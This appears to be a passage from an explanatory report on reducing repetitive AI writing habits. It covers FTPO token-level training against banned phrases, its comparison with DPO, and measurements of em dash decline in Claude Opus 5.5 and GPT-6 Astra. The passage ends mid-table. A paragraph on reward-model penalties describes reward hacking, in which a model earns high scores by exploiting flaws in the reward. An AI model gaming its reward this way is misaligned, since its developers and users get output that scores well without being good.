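Paech and colleagues illustrate the method with this example:

- **Context:** a request for a story, followed by the model's answer as far as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- **Rejected token:** "Elara"
- **Chosen tokens:** "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The software collects training examples without human labeling. It compiles a banlist from stories the model has written freely, then runs the same prompts again with the Antislop Sampler switched on. Whenever the sampler goes back to remove a banned pattern, the software saves the text before the pattern, the token that began it, and the alternatives that passed the min-p filter.

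The published settings for a list of 2,000 patterns discard any example with fewer than four alternatives. They also remove some examples for the most frequent patterns, which would otherwise dominate the training set. At most 12,000 examples remain.

Ordinary preference training compares two whole answers, so it can also reinforce words in the preferred answer that didn't make it better. This may have happened with OpenAI's goblins. In FTPO, the context is the same for every option, and the model learns only from the choice of the next token.

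Longer phrases are harder to isolate this way. For "voice barely above a whisper", the rejected token is "voice", and the example ends before the rest of the phrase. The model may learn to avoid "voice" only where the cliché is likely to follow, but it may also avoid the word in similar sentences that would have ended differently.

### The three parts of the loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. The FTPO loss has three parts:

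$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{target}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{nontarget}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

The preference term pushes each chosen token ahead of the rejected one. Let $y[c]$ be the logit of a chosen token $c$, $y[r]$ the logit of the rejected token, and $\Delta_c = y[c] - y[r]$ the lead of the chosen token. With a required lead, or margin, of $m$, the term is

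$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The clamp keeps each weight between 0 and 1. A chosen token has a weight of 1 if it scores no higher than the rejected token. The weight shrinks as the chosen token's lead grows, and is 0 once the lead reaches the margin.

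For example, take a margin of 2, a rejected token with a logit of 10, and two chosen tokens with logits of 9 and 11.5:

| Chosen logit | Lead | Weight | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 1 (capped from 1.5) | ln(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05 |
| 11.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | ln(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.97 |

The preference loss is the weighted average:

$$\frac{1 \times 3.05 + 0.25 \times 0.97}{1.25} \approx 2.63$$

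Most of it comes from the token that is still behind. If the other token reached 12, it would drop out entirely.

The second part is a loose tether on the chosen and rejected tokens, which together form the target set $T$. It penalises them for moving away from their logits in the untreated model, $y_{\text{ref}}$, but only beyond a free range $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\!\left(\left|y[j] - y_{\text{ref}}[j]\right| - \tau,\; 0\right)^2$$

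The third part is a tight tether on $N$, the set of all other tokens in the vocabulary, and it has no free range:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y[j] - y_{\text{ref}}[j]\right)^2$$

In the published settings, $\tau$ is 0.5, $\lambda_{\text{target}}$ is 0.05 and $\lambda_{\text{nontarget}}$ is 0.4. Moving all the target logits by 1 would add a penalty of 0.05 × 0.5², or 0.0125, while moving all the other logits by 1 would add 0.4, which is 32 times as much. The penalty therefore lets training push "Elara" down and "Nadia" up fairly freely, but strongly discourages changes to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

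Both tethers apply to logits, whereas many training methods penalise changes in probability, using a measure called KL divergence. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if "Elara" falls from 90 to 10 percent, the other tokens must gain 80 percentage points between them, even if their logits have not changed. A penalty on probabilities would penalise those gains and push down the logits of unrelated tokens.

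### How DPO differs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Paech and colleagues ran it on the same final-token examples, with one chosen token per example. In this setting, the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is how far the gap between the chosen and rejected logits has moved in the chosen token's favour since training began. The setting $\beta$ controls how soon the push weakens as the gap moves.

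The formula contains only the gap between two tokens' logits, so it doesn't hold either logit near its starting point or limit changes to the rest of the vocabulary. It also has no margin at which training stops. In the "Elara" example, "Nadia" leads by 2 once the gap has moved by 5.8. FTPO with a margin of 2 would stop widening the gap there, while DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would still push at about 72 percent of its initial strength.

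Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the push weaken too soon. It falls to about 4 percent of its initial strength by the time the gap has moved by 3.8, when the model would still write "Elara" about as often as "Nadia".

### What the tests found

In the main experiment, Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with both methods on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. To limit the damage, they updated only the last five layers and the output layer. They stopped training once the chosen tokens scored higher than the rejected ones in 85 percent of cases. They also applied FTPO to Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B with lists of 1,000 patterns.

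| Model and training | Suppression | Writing quality | Long-form score | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b, untreated | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
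| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2, untreated | – | 72.9 | 56.0 | 100 | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| FTPO, 1,000 patterns | 89.5% | 74.6 | 58.4 | 102.1 | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untreated | – | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 80.1% | 92.9% |
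| FTPO, 1,000 patterns | 66.4% | 63.2 | 35.6 | 99.7 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

GPT-5 scored writing quality with the same criteria as in the sampler tests. For the long-form score, Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens, written over several exchanges. The diversity score combines several measures of how varied a model's vocabulary is, scaled so that the untreated model scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

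FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at every list size. For the longest list, though, the two methods suppressed almost the same share of patterns, and the difference lay in the damage. DPO cut the long-form score nearly in half and the diversity score by a quarter, so its model avoided the old clichés but drew on a much narrower vocabulary. (The text of the paper puts DPO's loss in writing quality at 6 to 15 points. The figures in its results table give 4.8 to 13.2.)

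At a suppression rate of 92 percent, a story that would have contained 50 banned patterns would still contain about four, or about eight at the 83 percent measured for the longest list. The lower rate may be due to fewer training examples per pattern. If the cap of 12,000 examples applied to every list, the 2,000-pattern list had about six examples per pattern and the 8,000-pattern list only one or two.

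FTPO also had side effects. With the shortest list, it lowered gemma-3-12b's scores by 3.1 points on MMLU (DPO lowered it by 4.9) and 3.8 points on long-form writing. With the longest list, neither score fell. There is no obvious reason for a shorter list to do more harm. Only one model was trained per condition, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Still, the paper's claim that FTPO maintains or improves performance fits Mistral-Small better than gemma-3-12b with 2,000 patterns.

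Llama-3.3-70B was prone to repetition and other faults when trained on preferences, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. This preserved the quality of its writing but reduced suppression to 66 percent. Paech also warns that some models degrade more easily than others and that the best layers to train vary by model. Developers applying FTPO to a new model will therefore probably need some trial and error to get results like those for gemma-3-12b.

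### What happens without the safeguards

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b again with some parts of the loss weakened or strengthened, to see which parts matter. This time they aimed for the chosen tokens to win in 95 percent of cases. The last three columns give the average change in the logits.

| Version of FTPO | Suppression | Writing quality | Rejected | Chosen | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
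| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.93 | +1.23 | −0.26 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.02 | +1.48 | −0.35 |
| No tether on target tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.31 | −2.91 | −3.17 |
| Strong tether on target tokens | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.50 | +1.18 | +0.07 |

A margin of 16 is so large that the preference term effectively never switches off. The resulting model had the highest suppression rate of the trained models in the two tables, but its output had degenerated into repeating a single word. Text that repeats one word contains few phrases of any kind, including banned ones, so a suppression rate means little without a measure of quality.

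Removing the loose tether also lowered quality, but in a different way. The gap between the logits of chosen and rejected tokens moved by 5.4, compared with 5.2 under the default settings, while the logits of all other tokens fell by an average of 3.17. An equal fall across the whole vocabulary would not have changed the model's output probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The drop in quality suggests that some logits fell much further than others.

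With a strong tether, the writing stayed intact, but the chosen tokens were more likely than the rejected ones in only 74 percent of cases by the end of training, and nearly half of the banned patterns remained. The default settings fall between these extremes, and another model may need a different balance.

DPO has a similar trade-off, controlled by $\beta$. The main experiment used $\beta = 0.1$, which let the logits move far from their starting points. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO with $\beta = 1$ suppressed 74.7 percent of the patterns and FTPO suppressed 94.4 percent, so DPO left more than four times as many. Both methods lost less than 1 percent in quality, which makes this comparison fairer than the main one.

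Paech and colleagues describe unlikelihood training, an older method with a similar aim, as related work but leave it out of their comparison. The method, introduced in 2020 to stop models from getting stuck in loops, adds a penalty to the loss for unwanted tokens.

### What the tests leave open

As in the sampler tests, only language models judged the writing. Human ratings may not quickly provide a clear answer, because raters can disagree. *SlopBench* (2026), a comparison of repetitive writing in 18 models, cites an earlier study in which pairs of raters labelled texts as "slop" or not. Their agreement ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

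The tests also cover only fiction and three open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts determine which habits the training removes, so a model that has stopped writing "voice barely above a whisper" may still use clichés in business emails. Results for fiction are also a poor guide to other kinds of writing. *SlopBench* tested models on 112 tasks in four domains and found that their ranking changed from one domain to another.

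The reported FTPO results don't cover em dashes or "it's not X, it's Y". The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list leave the rules against "it's not X, it's Y" off. A developer could turn them on, but each training example for that pattern would then train the model against the negative word at its start, such as "isn't", and the model might begin to avoid negative statements in general.

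Em dashes look easier to target. Paech explains that developers can add their own strings to the banlist and the software will train the model to avoid them. The software normally ignores a banned string inside a longer word, but not if the string begins or ends with punctuation, so it would find a dash even when there are no spaces around it. It is unknown whether FTPO could remove such a common mark without harming the surrounding sentences.

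Mistakes in the banlist matter more in training than with a sampler, because a user cannot switch off what the model has learned to avoid. Paech and colleagues warn that the method could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles. They recommend that a person review any banlist before a company uses it in a product.

### An outside test with character names

No one is known to have independently repeated the comparison between FTPO and DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. It measured how often 20 models, including an FTPO-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, reuse the same character names. Each model wrote about 200 stories in four languages, based on sets of five pictures or the corresponding words.

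| Measure | Untreated Gemma 3 27B | FTPO version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random characters share a name | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Characters called Tiber | 68 | 47 |
| Characters called Elara | 42 | 15 or fewer |
| Characters called Elias | 20 | 18 |

The training roughly halved the repetition of names. "Elara" became much rarer, but the frequency of "Elias" hardly changed, and "Tiber" remained the most common name. A likely reason is that the banlist came from stories written for other prompts, in which "Tiber" may have been too rare to make the list.

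A simpler method did better on the same measure. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues listed the untreated model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt and told the model to avoid them, the chance of a shared name fell to 3.0 percent. The list had an advantage because it came from the model's own stories for the same task. Still, the result shows that a developer with one narrow task may get more from a well-chosen list in the prompt than from a model trained on a general list.

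Mozo Quesada and colleagues also counted how often sentences began with the same four words, to find stock openings such as "In the heart of". Of everything they tried, only the FTPO version reduced this repetition, halving it in English but having no effect on the most common Spanish opening. The model may have learned to avoid particular English wordings rather than stock phrases in general. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single run, with only about 80 English stories and 40 Spanish ones per model.

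### Other ways to train against overused writing

Several other methods change what a model learns to prefer, though no known study compares any of them with FTPO on the same banlist. Some refine DPO, and *TokenRatio* (2026) describes two of these that work at the token level. TDPO adds a constraint at each token to control how far the model drifts, and TIS-DPO gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to an answer's reward. Both address weaknesses that hurt DPO in the tests above, but they are designed to improve answers in general and don't start from a list of unwanted phrases.

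Another group of methods rewards variety. Diverse Preference Optimization, a 2025 method that Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise, selects training pairs by how rare an answer is as well as how good it is. A related method adds signals for novelty and surprise to DPO. A developer who uses these methods doesn't need to know the model's clichés in advance, which helps when the habits are hard to list. But the developer also has less control, because a model could become more varied overall and still use the one phrase that users complain about.

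A developer can also change the reward during reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did when it removed the signal that favoured goblins. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. In the creative-writing run, a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself took effect at step 10, and one for garbled text fragments at step 15. Another penalised stories that continued past their natural end with repeated epilogues.

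These penalties are written in ordinary language, so they can cover faults that a search for fixed strings would miss, such as an unnecessary epilogue. But a grader has to judge each story against them, and that judgment can be wrong in ways that a search for "Elara" cannot.

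## Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: few em dashes, many other habits

Two leading models released in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write very few em dashes even when they aren't asked to avoid them. Neither company is known to have explained how it did this, so the evidence comes mainly from outsiders' counts of writing habits in the models' output.

### What Graphite measured

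Graphite, a digital marketing agency, published a study of AI writing habits on 16 September and added Opus 5.5 on 1 October. The extended version, *AI Tells* (2026), compares articles by ten models with human articles on the same 9,974 topics. All the human articles predate ChatGPT. Franzen reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) that every model received the same fixed prompt, which did not ask it to imitate people or avoid known AI habits. The results therefore describe each model's default style.

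Graphite calls a word, phrase or pattern a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers do, after adjusting for the amount of text. A tell must also meet minimum frequency thresholds. Some tells are phrases with a gap of up to three words, such as "why _ matters".

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | – | about 0.35 (estimate) |
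| Tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | slightly fewer than Astra | about 3,700 |
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose, 0 to 100 (humans: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | – | 7.91 |

In the September version of *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) estimated that Astra's em dash rate was 88 percent below the human rate. *AI Tells* also described Opus 5's rate as similar to the human rate. If people wrote about 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, Astra wrote about 0.35. Opus 5.5 wrote about one per 67,000 words.

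Whether Opus 5 already used em dashes at a human rate depends on which human writing it is compared with. Pew counted 0.58 em dashes per 1,000 words on web pages from early 2023, and Opus 5 used them at five times that rate. Opus 5.5's rate is far below both human baselines, and Astra's is probably below both.

The em dash rate in OpenAI's models fell over several models. Graphite found 95 percent fewer em dashes in Astra than in GPT-5, which implies a rate of about 7 per 1,000 words for GPT-5. Freeburg had already measured a low rate in GPT-5.4. Anthropic's rate fell by 99 percent between two consecutive Opus models.

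### How a total can fall while single habits grow

The divergence score and the number of tells measure different things. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the divergence score fell by 19 percent and the number of tells by only 4 percent.

Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* identifies the score as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often two collections of text use each word. If $P(w)$ is a word's share of all the words in the human articles, $Q(w)$ its share in the model's articles, and $M(w)$ the average of the two, then

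$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if both collections use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

Common words dominate the sum. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of the words in human articles and 4 percent in a model's articles, which adds about 0.0004 to the score. Suppose also that people write "dependable" twice per million words and the model writes it 46 times, the ratio of 23 that Graphite found for Opus 5.5. This adds only about 0.000018. If the next version of the model used "the" at the human rate, it could overuse 20 more words as heavily as "dependable" and still get a better score.

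Habitual phrases affect the score even less. "Can help you" is eight times as common in Opus 5.5 as in Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" is twelve times as common. But "can", "help" and "you" are already common words, so a few more uses of each hardly change their shares.

The count of tells has a different weakness, because it ignores how strong each habit is. "This matters" appears 116 times as often in Opus 5.5's articles as in human ones, but it counts as one tell, just like a phrase that appears 2.1 times as often. If Anthropic reduced "this matters" to three times the human rate, readers would notice, but the count would not change.

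One mannerism can produce several tells. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the study, reports that "matters because" appears at 146 times the human rate and that "this matters because" never appears in the human articles. These phrases, along with "this matters" and "why _ matters", probably reflect a single habit of telling readers that something is important. Opus 5.5 therefore has fewer than 2,548 separate habits.

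Even good writing would not bring the count to zero. The human articles presumably come from many authors whose preferences average out, whereas each model is in effect one author working from one prompt. A prolific columnist compared with the same articles would also have tells. Applying Graphite's method to a single human author would show how many tells are normal for one writer. Without that comparison, a change in the count is more informative than the count itself.

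### Which habits came and went

The phrase "is genuinely" is 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5. Willison had presumed that Anthropic dropped its ban on "genuinely" with Opus 4.7 because that model no longer had the habit. But Opus 5 came after Opus 4.7, so the habit had either survived or come back.

Opus 5.5 uses few em dashes but keeps other familiar patterns. Graphite found that it uses "rather than simply" 32 times as often as humans do, and "is more than a _ it" 98 times as often. Both make a contrast much like "it's not X, it's Y". The model also tends to use adjectives that praise something without describing it, such as "thoughtful" and "meaningful", and transitions such as "looking ahead".

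Astra relies more heavily on corrections and qualifications. Druck found that corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just", counted together, were 12 times as common in Astra's articles as in human ones. Clubic reports that "does not establish" is 275 times as common in Astra as in Opus 5.5. Some reward models are known to favour "rather than" clauses. OpenAI's may have encouraged these habits in the same way, but nobody outside the company can check.

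Astra has slightly more tells than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45 percent of the tells found in either model appear in both. If each model has about 3,700 tells, roughly 2,300 are shared and 1,400 are new in Astra. For instance, "in addition" is 14 times as common in Sol's articles as in Astra's, and "need not" is 17 times as common in Astra's as in Sol's. Some of the 1,400 may reflect only small changes, because a phrase that rose from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate would count as a new tell.

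Over a longer period, Anthropic's models have improved, while OpenAI's have not shown similar progress. Franzen reports 3,746 tells for Claude Opus 4 and 3,059 for Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 has about a third fewer than Opus 4. Druck found that Astra's word use is further from human writing than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

### What the mannered-prose score adds

"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for writing that uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Claude's score for it rose by 19 percent from Opus 4 to Opus 5, then fell by 37 percent in Opus 5.5, to below the Opus 4 level. Opus 5.5 scores 1.6 times as high as humans, and Astra scores 1.2 times as high.

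Claude Opus 5 scored the articles on a subset of 1,000 topics without knowing who had written each one. A model may favour its own writing even when it isn't told which text is its own. That bias would have helped Opus 5, but its articles scored worse than those of Opus 5.5, Astra or the human writers, so self-preference cannot explain the improvement in Opus 5.5. Opus 5 could still be biased in another way, because it may recognise flourishes typical of Claude models more readily than those typical of OpenAI's. Repeating the test with an OpenAI model as the judge would help rule this out.

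The scores are also ratings without a natural unit. Inc. Russia takes the ratio of 1.6 to mean that Opus 5.5 chooses imagery over direct statement 1.6 times as often as people do, but the study did not count metaphors. All the averages are in the bottom fifth of the scale, and the study does not establish how large a difference must be for a reader to notice it.

### How well other measurements agree

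Graphite is a marketing company, and Gizmodo advised caution for that reason, according to Clubic. Graphite has made its articles and lists of tells available for download, so others can check the counts. The em dash result has separate support from Arena, the model-comparison site.

Arena analysed chat answers that models wrote at high reasoning settings in August and September 2026. The Chinese technology site behind ITHome's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) gives these figures:

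| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Both analyses found a very large drop in em dashes, but the rates they measured were quite different. Opus 5 used five times as many em dashes in Arena's chat answers as in Graphite's articles, and Opus 5.5 used more than 50 times as many. Opus 5.5 averages about 0.4 em dashes per answer on Arena, so if dashes occur independently, about one answer in three has at least one. A user could therefore still see em dashes regularly in conversations with Opus 5.5 but might never see one in articles it drafts.

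Graphite gave every model the same topics, while people on Arena may have asked Opus 5 different questions from those they asked Opus 5.5. But Arena's data come from real requests, and Graphite used only one prompt for one kind of text.

Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports that ten of Arena's twelve style measures moved in the direction Arena counts as better. Answers got longer, despite a general trend towards economy. The French site menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* adds that hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common.

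An earlier analysis by The Economist shows that the em dash had become a poor sign of AI writing before either model came out. The technology writer John Gruber quoted it on 11 August 2026. The magazine asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles from AI-generated summaries, without searching the web. It then compared 1.2 million words of human and AI text, and checked the results against American journalism and popular novels. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the study.

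The Economist's finding about Claude differs from Graphite's, which puts Opus 5 close to the human rate. The magazine may have tested another Claude model, and its journalists may use fewer dashes than the web writers in Graphite's sample. The sources also disagree about commas: The Economist found fewer in AI text than in human text, while Inc. Russia lists frequent commas among Opus 5.5's distinguishing features. The Economist's result is partly due to content, because the models did not quote experts and so their text needed less punctuation.

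A study from April 2026 looked beyond punctuation, at phrases typical of chatbots. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, gave eight models 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese. They searched the 160,000 responses for known phrases, such as "That's a great question!" and "It's important to note that", and combined the results into a Verbal Tic Index:

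$$\text{VTI} = 0.3\,T + 0.2\,(1 - D) + 0.3\,S + 0.2\,R$$

$T$ is the share of responses with at least one tic, $D$ a measure of varied vocabulary, $S$ a score for flattery and stock sympathy, and $R$ the rate of repeated phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest index, at 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest, at 0.295. GPT-5.4 scored 0.411 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.317.

As with divergence, a model with a good overall score can still have one strong habit. Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-lowest index and the lowest rate of flattering openers, but in Chinese it used stock expressions of sympathy more than any other model, 456 times per 1,000 responses. Tic rates also varied by task, averaging 0.55 for emotional support and 0.09 for translation, and roughly doubled over a 20-turn conversation. If these patterns hold for newer models, Graphite's single-prompt articles give an incomplete picture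 of how Opus 5.5 and Astra write.

Inconsistencies in the paper make its exact figures hard to trust. Wu and colleagues date all their requests to 1–15 March 2026, about a month before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Unless they had early access, either the dates or the model name must be wrong. They also say Claude had the lowest sycophancy index, at 0.312, but their table gives DeepSeek 0.298. They have not released the raw responses, so nobody else can resolve these contradictions.

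A developer could remove every phrase on Graphite's list and still leave some habits in place. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models overuse several constructions that take readers more effort than paraphrases do, including unusual word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and inanimate things as the subjects of sentences. The effects were smaller in a set of essays than in conversations, and models differed considerably.

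### Whether the companies targeted the em dash

Gregory Druck, who led the Graphite research, told Franzen his "guess" is that developers test for well-known tells and try to remove them. Graphite's counts cannot show what happened in training.

According to menow.fr, Anthropic described work on writing quality, clarity and closer adherence to users' style instructions in its launch announcement for Opus 5.5. The model was supposed to get to the point faster and use fewer heavy phrases. The site's account does not mention em dashes.

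Anthropic had also identified mannered prose as a fault before it released Opus 5.5. It offers users of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out three weeks earlier, an instruction that defines mannered prose and gives "a dial worth turning" as a mannered version of "a parameter worth varying". *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a short lesson from the training company DAIR.AI, reproduces the instruction. The lower score for Opus 5.5 would fit an attempt to train away a fault that Anthropic had first handled with a prompt, as OpenAI did with goblins.

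For OpenAI, the evidence of an intent to reduce em dashes is older. Altman called for a fix in July 2025, and the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 banned them. Neither shows that OpenAI trained Astra to avoid them.

OpenAI's advice to developers concerns other habits. The Japanese site TechFeed reproduces a suggested prompt, apparently from OpenAI's guide to Astra, that lists stock words, summarising last lines, invented compound terms and contrasts the user did not ask for. The last item matches Druck's finding about corrective framing, which suggests that training had not removed that habit and that developers had to address it through prompts.

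By contrast, OpenAI's guide to the next version, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no list of forbidden phrases. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "more concise and direct by default", and its sample prompts mostly give positive instructions, such as to use the active voice and the user's own terminology. The guide also warns of the model's habit of carrying shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer. Graphite's figures do not cover this model or the newer Claude model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

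The measurements are better evidence than the companies' statements. By Graphite's count, Opus 5 already used em dashes at close to the human rate. Opus 5.5's rate fell to less than 1 percent of the human rate. A penalty on every em dash would cause such a drop. A general improvement in style is unlikely to, because moving closer to ordinary human writing should have left the rate about the same.

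Shorter sentences cannot explain the drop either. Arena's figures imply that Opus 5 used an em dash in about one in five sentences and Opus 5.5 in about one in 125, counting at most one per sentence. The rate per sentence fell by 96 percent, slightly more than the rate per word.

Anthropic probably targeted the em dash specifically, perhaps with an automatic check, since software can find the character far more easily than it can detect a formulaic ending. Preference tuning could also have pushed em dashes towards zero without a specific rule, if human raters or a reward model had penalized them as a sign of AI writing. But that should have reduced other well-known signs too, and Franzen reports that the combined strength of 11 familiar features tracked by Graphite, including formulaic endings, fell by only 6 percent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

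The change is probably in Opus 5.5's weights rather than in a system prompt, because Arena presumably reaches the model through the API, where Anthropic's chat-app prompts do not apply. The method is unknown. Anthropic could have filtered em dashes out of the training examples, penalised them during reinforcement learning, or done both. Graphite's count may also include double hyphens, which Druck treats as a form of em dash. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* found double hyphens in the previous model's code.

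## What takes the place of a suppressed habit

A model that stops using em dashes still has to join its clauses somehow. Take this sentence:

"The museum closed its east wing—the roof had leaked for years—and moved the paintings upstairs."

If a developer suppresses the dashes, the model could write any of these:

- A different mark: "The museum closed its east wing -- the roof had leaked for years -- and moved the paintings upstairs." An en dash or a hyphen with spaces around it would do the same job.
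- A different construction: "The museum closed its east wing (the roof had leaked for years) and moved the paintings upstairs." A colon or semicolon could also introduce the explanation if it came at the end.
- A rewritten sentence: "Because the roof had leaked for years, the museum closed its east wing and moved the paintings upstairs."

The double hyphens and parentheses are substitute forms because they do what the dashes did. An unrelated habit may grow at the same time. For example, if the model started adding "This matters because the building is a landmark", that sentence would not replace a dash. Some of the phrases that became more common in Claude Opus 5.5 may be unrelated habits like this.

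A substitute can be an improvement. According to a Wikipedia guide to signs of AI writing, quoted by FlowingData, models put em dashes where people are more likely to use commas, parentheses, colons or hyphens. A model that switched to commas in those places would be writing more like a person, whereas switching to double hyphens would only change how the interruption looks.

An Australian advertising agency invented the "am dash", a replacement for the em dash that it advertised as "unusable by AI". Writers type "am-", and a special font displays the new mark. Shady Characters (2025), a blog about punctuation, points out that a chatbot can easily make the same substitution.

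### Why a ban can create a new favourite

When software blocks a word completely, the word's probability goes to the alternatives. If the blocked word had probability $p_b$, the probability of every other word $i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_b}$$

In the earlier invented example, a model continued "Once upon a time, Princess" with "Elara" 90 percent of the time and "Nadia" 2 percent. Blocking "Elara" makes every other name ten times as likely, so "Nadia" rises to 20 percent and could become the next name readers complain about.

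Blocking an em dash with a probability of 21 percent has a smaller effect, multiplying the probability of every alternative by only 1.27. If the comma had 58 percent and the full stop 21, they would rise to 73 and 27 percent. Instructions and training don't necessarily follow this formula, because they can also change the logits of the alternatives.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw such a shift in character names. When they banned "Elara", "Hemlock" became more common, which they call a balloon effect. A ban can still be worthwhile. Banning 20 overused names greatly reduced repetition overall, even though other names must have replaced them.

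They predict that banning "shimmer" would similarly produce more "glimmer", but they present this as a hypothesis that needs testing for each kind of phrase. Replacing a phrase can also change the rest of the sentence, while replacing a name usually doesn't.

Another of their results looks more like an unrelated habit growing. In one condition, a general instruction to avoid clichés raised their measure of stock openings from 32.5 to 53.8 percent. Chance may have exaggerated the increase, because the samples were small and the researchers chose this condition to show that such instructions can make openings worse.

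### En dashes and double hyphens

*Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes a session from a developer's coding logs in which the developer switched from Claude Fable to Claude Opus 5 partway through. Fable had written 11 em dashes in code comments, and Opus 5 wrote 36 double hyphens instead. The developer noticed no such change in chat replies, which had as many em dashes as before.

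These are raw counts, so Opus 5 may simply have written more comments. Double hyphens also have other uses in code, such as introducing command options, and the post does not specify whether the counts excluded them.

There is also no sign that a ban caused the switch. A general effort to remove em dashes should have affected the chat replies too. The coding tool may have given the two models different instructions. Codex, for example, has instructions specific to GPT-5.5. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5 to prefer plain keyboard characters in code, where unusual characters can cause errors.

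In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers gave five short writing tasks to each of 27 models on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many companies. Claude Opus 4.1 used five en dashes and no em dashes across its five answers. At about 100 words per answer, that is roughly one en dash per 100 words. The Claude models from version 4.5 onwards used between 1.0 and 1.3 em dashes per 100 words, so Opus 4.1 may have had much the same habit, but with en dashes.

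Five dashes are too few for a precise comparison, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 per 100 words. Which mark a model uses may depend on the task. Chambers reports that Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to use en dashes, but Freeburg counted 8.29 em dashes per 1,000 words in essays by the same model.

*Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* compared 17 models on five writing tasks, such as a Reddit post about an overlooked novel. It counted en dashes only when they had spaces around them, which leaves out ranges like 1914–18. The table shows the totals for six of the models.

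| Model | Em dashes | Spaced en dashes |
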